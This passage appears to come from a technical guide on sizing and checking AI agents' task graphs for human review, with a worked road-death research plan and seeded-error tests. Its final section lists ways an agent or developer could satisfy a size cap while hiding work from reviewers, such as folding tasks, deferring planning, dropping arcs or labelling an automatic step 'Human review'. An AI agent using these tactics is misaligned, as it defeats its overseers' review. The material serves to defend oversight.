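1. *Translate the plan.* Draw one node for each piece of work that a reviewer might want to accept or reject separately, and one arc for each result that a task uses. Don't count notes or settings. Record whether the agent declared each arc, a log shows it, or a program inferred it from the wording. Reviewers should treat inferred arcs as guesses.
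2. *Calculate the metrics.* *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) adds two simple ones: depth, which is the number of tool calls in the longest dependent chain, and breadth, which is the total number of calls divided by depth. The same calculation works for tasks. A broad graph often repeats the same work for many items, so its branches may fit into one diagram. A deep one is easier to divide into stages.
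3. *Run automatic checks.* Look for missing transfers, dead ends, tasks that can never start, and sensitive actions without an approval.
4. *Restructure the graph* if the delay is acceptable and the agent will follow the new order.
5. *Fold repeated or self-contained parts* into modules.
6. *Rewrite the labels* so that they include the recipient, amount or source on which the decision depends.
7. *Compare the result with the cap.* If it is still too large, divide the job into stages and have someone approve each stage before it begins.

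A program can do step 3 very quickly. The structural checks by Xavier and colleagues took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes and 10,713 arcs. When a check fails, the program shows a path to the problem. In one test workflow for sorting emails, the path led from the start to a draft reply that no step would send. The program doesn't judge what a language model writes, so it couldn't tell whether the reply was correct.

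The optional check for approvals has to change before it can handle task graphs. It removes every human step and reports a problem if a path still leads to a sensitive action. This makes sense when the workflow follows one of several alternative paths. But in a task graph, "Send report" might have to wait for both "Get approval" and "Find email addresses". The check would find a path through "Find email addresses" and raise a false alarm, although the agent can't send the report before someone approves it. In a task graph without choices, the program only has to confirm that at least one path leads from the approval to the action.

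For step 7, a company could begin with these caps.

| What to limit | Provisional cap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in one diagram, including connectors | 30 | Close to the 31 nodes that people read very efficiently in the older experiments |
| Nodes in one diagram that isn't structured | 20 | Judgment |
| Different tasks in the whole review | 40 | About two full diagrams |
| Reading time for the whole review | 30 minutes | Judgment |

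Only the first number is based on experiments, and those measured comprehension of BPMN diagrams rather than task graphs. The lower cap for unstructured diagrams is a precaution, because experiments have had mixed results on whether structure helps readers. The last two caps are included because several small diagrams can together be more than a person can review carefully.

### A research plan with 60 tasks

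Suppose a city asks an agent to find out how ten other cities reduced road deaths. The agent plans 60 tasks.

| Task | Waits for | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read request | nothing | 1 |
| Choose cities | Read request | 1 |
| Define road death | Read request | 1 |
| Find sources | Choose cities | 10, one per city |
| Extract figures | Find sources for the same city, Define road death | 10 |
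| Extract policies | Find sources for the same city | 10 |
| Check figures | Extract figures for the same city | 10 |
| Summarize city | Check figures and Extract policies for the same city | 10 |
| Build table | all ten "Check figures" tasks | 1 |
| Compare policies | all ten "Summarize city" tasks | 1 |
| Draft report | Build table, Compare policies | 1 |
| Check citations | Draft report | 1 |
| Revise report | Check citations | 1 |
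| Get approval | Revise report | 1 |
| Send report | Get approval | 1 |

With its connectors drawn, this graph has 106 nodes, more than three times the provisional cap. It also contains two kinds of N, the pattern that prevents a task graph from being structured. In one, "Extract figures" needs the definition of a road death, but "Extract policies" doesn't. In the other, the table needs only the checked figures, while each city summary also needs the policies.

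Two added dependencies remove every N. The agent now defines "road death" before it chooses the cities, which is sensible anyway because some cities may not publish comparable figures. It also waits for all ten summaries before it builds the table. These dependencies fix the order of 41 more of the 1,770 pairs of tasks and lengthen the longest chain by one task. The agent still takes the table's numbers from "Check figures", so the new dependency on the summaries should have the label "order only".

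Each city's five tasks now have one way in and one way out, so they fit into a module. Since all ten modules are alike, the reviewer needs to see only one:

```
Overview
Read request → Define road death → Choose cities → Research city (×10) → AND1
AND1 → Build table → AND2
AND1 → Compare policies → AND2
AND2 → Draft report → Check citations → Revise report → Get approval → Send report

Research city
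Find sources → AND1
AND1 → Extract figures → Check figures → AND2
AND1 → Extract policies → AND2
AND2 → Summarize city
```

| Metric | Original | Restructured | Overview | Research city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, counting a module as one | 60 | 60 | 11 | 5 |
| Connectors | 46 | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| Total nodes | 106 | 84 | 13 | 7 |
| Arcs | 144 | 103 | 13 | 7 |
| Arcs per node | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
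| Maximum connector degree | 11 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Token splits | 39 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Depth, in tasks | 12 | 13 | 10 | 4 |
| Breadth | 5.0 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Structured | no | yes | yes | yes |

Restructuring removes almost half of the connectors, but the graph still has 84 nodes. Most of the improvement comes from showing the repeated work once. Together, the two diagrams have 20 nodes and contain 15 different tasks. If each task has a 150-word instruction, the reviewer reads 2,250 words instead of 9,000, which takes 9 minutes instead of 36 at 250 words per minute.

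This shortcut is safe only if the ten modules are alike. A program should compare their tasks, arcs, tools and instructions, ignoring the city's name, and list every difference. If the agent plans to translate the sources for one city or log in to a paid database for another, the reviewer should see those modules separately. The overview must also keep the "×10" and a link to the list of cities. Without them, it would look like a plan to study a single city and would have the same metrics as that plan.

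The labels should also be more specific. "Check figures" could become "Compare death figures with the national database", and "Send report" should name the recipient. The reviewer should also know that all ten modules use the same definition of a road death. If one city counts only people who die at the scene and another includes deaths within 30 days, every later comparison is affected, so the definition is worth checking early.

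### Replacing the provisional cap with a measured one

To find the plan size at which its own reviewers begin to miss faults, a company can plant errors in its plans. It should plant several kinds, such as these.

| Kind of error | Example in the road-death plan |
|---|---|
| Missing task | Nobody checks the figures for one city. |
| Wrong dependency | "Build table" uses the extracted figures instead of the checked ones. |
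| Wrong detail | The agent compares deaths per vehicle, but the city asked for deaths per resident. |
| Bad assumption | The agent treats 2020 as an ordinary year, although lockdowns reduced traffic. |
| Unwanted action | The agent publishes the draft on a public website. |

The test should leave out errors that the company's software already catches, because reviewers wouldn't normally see them. It should include them only when the company wants to know what would happen if the software failed.

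The test must vary size and structure separately. One design uses plans with 15, 30 and 60 tasks, each in a structured and an unstructured version with the same number of tasks and arcs. The same error should appear at every size, with more correct work around it in the larger plans. Otherwise, a difference between sizes could mean that one error was easier to spot than another. This problem makes the results of He and colleagues hard to interpret. Each reviewer should see a given error only once, and the order of the plans should differ between reviewers.

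Some plans must contain no errors, so that the company can also count false alarms. Reviewers should say what is wrong with each plan they reject, since they might reject a flawed plan for the wrong reason.

A quick review of a very large plan may mean that the reviewer gave up. In an experiment by Yoghourdjian and colleagues, people generally took longer on larger networks, but not at the highest density. Pupil dilation and most measures of brain activity rose with difficulty and then fell for the hardest networks, probably because people had given up.

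#### How certain is the result?

Suppose reviewers find 24 of 30 errors in plans with 30 tasks. The detection rate *p* is 80%, but with only *n* = 30 chances to find an error, it is quite uncertain. The Wilson method gives the limits of a 95% interval:

```
(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),  with z = 1.96

(0.864 ± 0.157) / 1.128 = 0.63 and 0.90
```

The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%, so a company that requires at least 70% can't yet be confident that its reviewers achieve it. If the reviewers found 80 of 100 errors, the observed rate would still be 80%, but the range would narrow to between 71% and 87%, which is high enough to meet the requirement.

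Even these intervals are too narrow if the same people review several plans, since a careful person is likely to do well on all of them. If ten people looked for three errors each and each person's results were moderately correlated (0.2), the 30 answers would give about as much information as 21 independent ones. The interval would then run from 59% to 92%.

Suppose reviewers find 18 of 30 errors (60%) in plans with 60 tasks. That is 20 percentage points below 80%, but the interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +41 points, so the larger size may have made no difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 80% to 60%, the company would need about 82 reviews of faulty plans at each size. For a drop from 80% to 70%, it would need about 290.

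Few companies can run a test that large all at once, but they could plant errors in everyday work instead. About three a week would produce in a year the 164 reviews needed to compare two sizes. Reviewers should know that some plans contain planted errors, and the system must keep those plans from running even if someone approves them. Everyday reviews are also more realistic than a separate test, in which people look harder because they expect to find mistakes.

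Reviewers can do well on average and still miss most errors of one kind. The 24 errors they found could include all 10 missing tasks and all 10 wrong dependencies, but only 4 of the 10 wrong details. In that case, a smaller graph might do little to help reviewers find wrong details, and the company would be better off showing the source next to each detail. With only 10 errors of each kind, the interval for the share of wrong details found runs from 17% to 69%, so the company should collect more data before it makes any expensive changes.

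#### From detection rates to a cap

A size limit is worthwhile only if reviewers find a larger share of the errors in smaller plans. Suppose 2% of tasks contain an error, so a 60-task plan has 1.2 errors on average. If reviewers find 80% of errors at any size, they will miss an average of 0.24 errors whether they review the plan as a whole or in three parts of 20 tasks. If they find 80% in plans of 20 tasks but only 60% in plans of 60, dividing the plan cuts the average number of missed errors from 0.48 to 0.24. This assumes that dividing the plan doesn't hide anything, such as a conflict between two parts.

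The company should choose the lowest acceptable detection rate before it sees the results. It can then set the cap at the largest size for which the lower end of the interval is above that rate and false alarms and review times are acceptable. If structured plans pass at 60 tasks and unstructured ones only at 30, it needs two caps. If neither size nor structure makes a clear difference, the company has little reason to make the agent redraw its graphs and should look at labels, sources and the choice of reviewers instead.

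A limit measured in one company may not suit another. When *GRADE* (2026) predicted agents' failures from dependencies alone, the predictions did worse than chance on two of six new collections with one statistical method and on four of six with another. This evidence is about agents' failures, not reviewers' mistakes, but both may depend on the kind of work. A company should repeat the test when it starts using agents for a different kind of job, and also when it changes the model, because a new model may make different errors.

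### Meeting the cap without making review easier

Once a cap exists, an agent or its developer can satisfy it in ways that make the review worse.

| How the graph gets smaller | What the reviewer no longer sees | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| One node covers several tasks, such as "Research and publish". | The order of the tasks and the act of publishing | Count every task a node can start, and give each outside action its own node. |
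| One task is "Plan the remaining work". | Everything the agent plans later | Require a new review if later tasks need new tools, data or recipients. |
| Choices and loops move into long instructions. | When the agent will repeat or skip work | Limit the reading time, and put conditions in the labels. |
| The agent leaves out arcs. | Which results a task relies on | Compare the graph with the data each task actually reads. |
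| One job becomes several small plans. | The combined effect | Apply the cap to the whole request. |
| An automatic step has the name "Human review". | That nobody approves anything | Identify an approval by the person who must respond. |

The first of these can happen without intent to deceive. Wu and colleagues report that 54% of the n8n templates contain a "Code" node and 34% an "AI Agent" node. A code node can hold a whole program, and an agent node can make its own plan while it runs. A template with five nodes may therefore involve more decisions than one with 25.

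Work can also move outside the graph for good reasons. Moonshot AI's system creates agents as it runs instead of following a predefined workflow, so there may be no complete graph to approve in advance. Claude Code can split one request into several workflows, for example one to understand the code, one to change it and one to test the change, and each might be small enough to meet the limit on its own. In both cases, the reviewer could approve limits on the whole job, such as which files the agents may change and how much they may spend, and the system would have to enforce them.

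The naming problem already affects checking software. The program by Xavier and colleagues finds human steps in one popular framework by searching for the word "human" in step names. It misses a real approval step called "Manager sign-off" and could accept an automatic step called "Human review". They plan to check instead for the point where the workflow pauses for a person, which is harder to fake.

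Saved approvals create a similar gap. When someone runs a saved workflow in Claude Code, they can turn off future approval prompts for it in that project. A saved workflow can take new input each time, so a person might approve it for three files and later run it on 3,000 without another prompt. The graph would be the same size both times. A company could require a new approval whenever the number of items, the recipients or the permissions go beyond what the reviewer saw.

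The seeded-error test can show whether a cap only hides complexity, if some of the errors are inside folded nodes and long instructions. Suppose that after the company introduces a cap, reviewers find 90% of the errors in the overview but only 30% of those inside the nodes. If half of the errors are in each place, reviewers find 60% overall, less than the 80% they might have found in a larger graph that showed every task.
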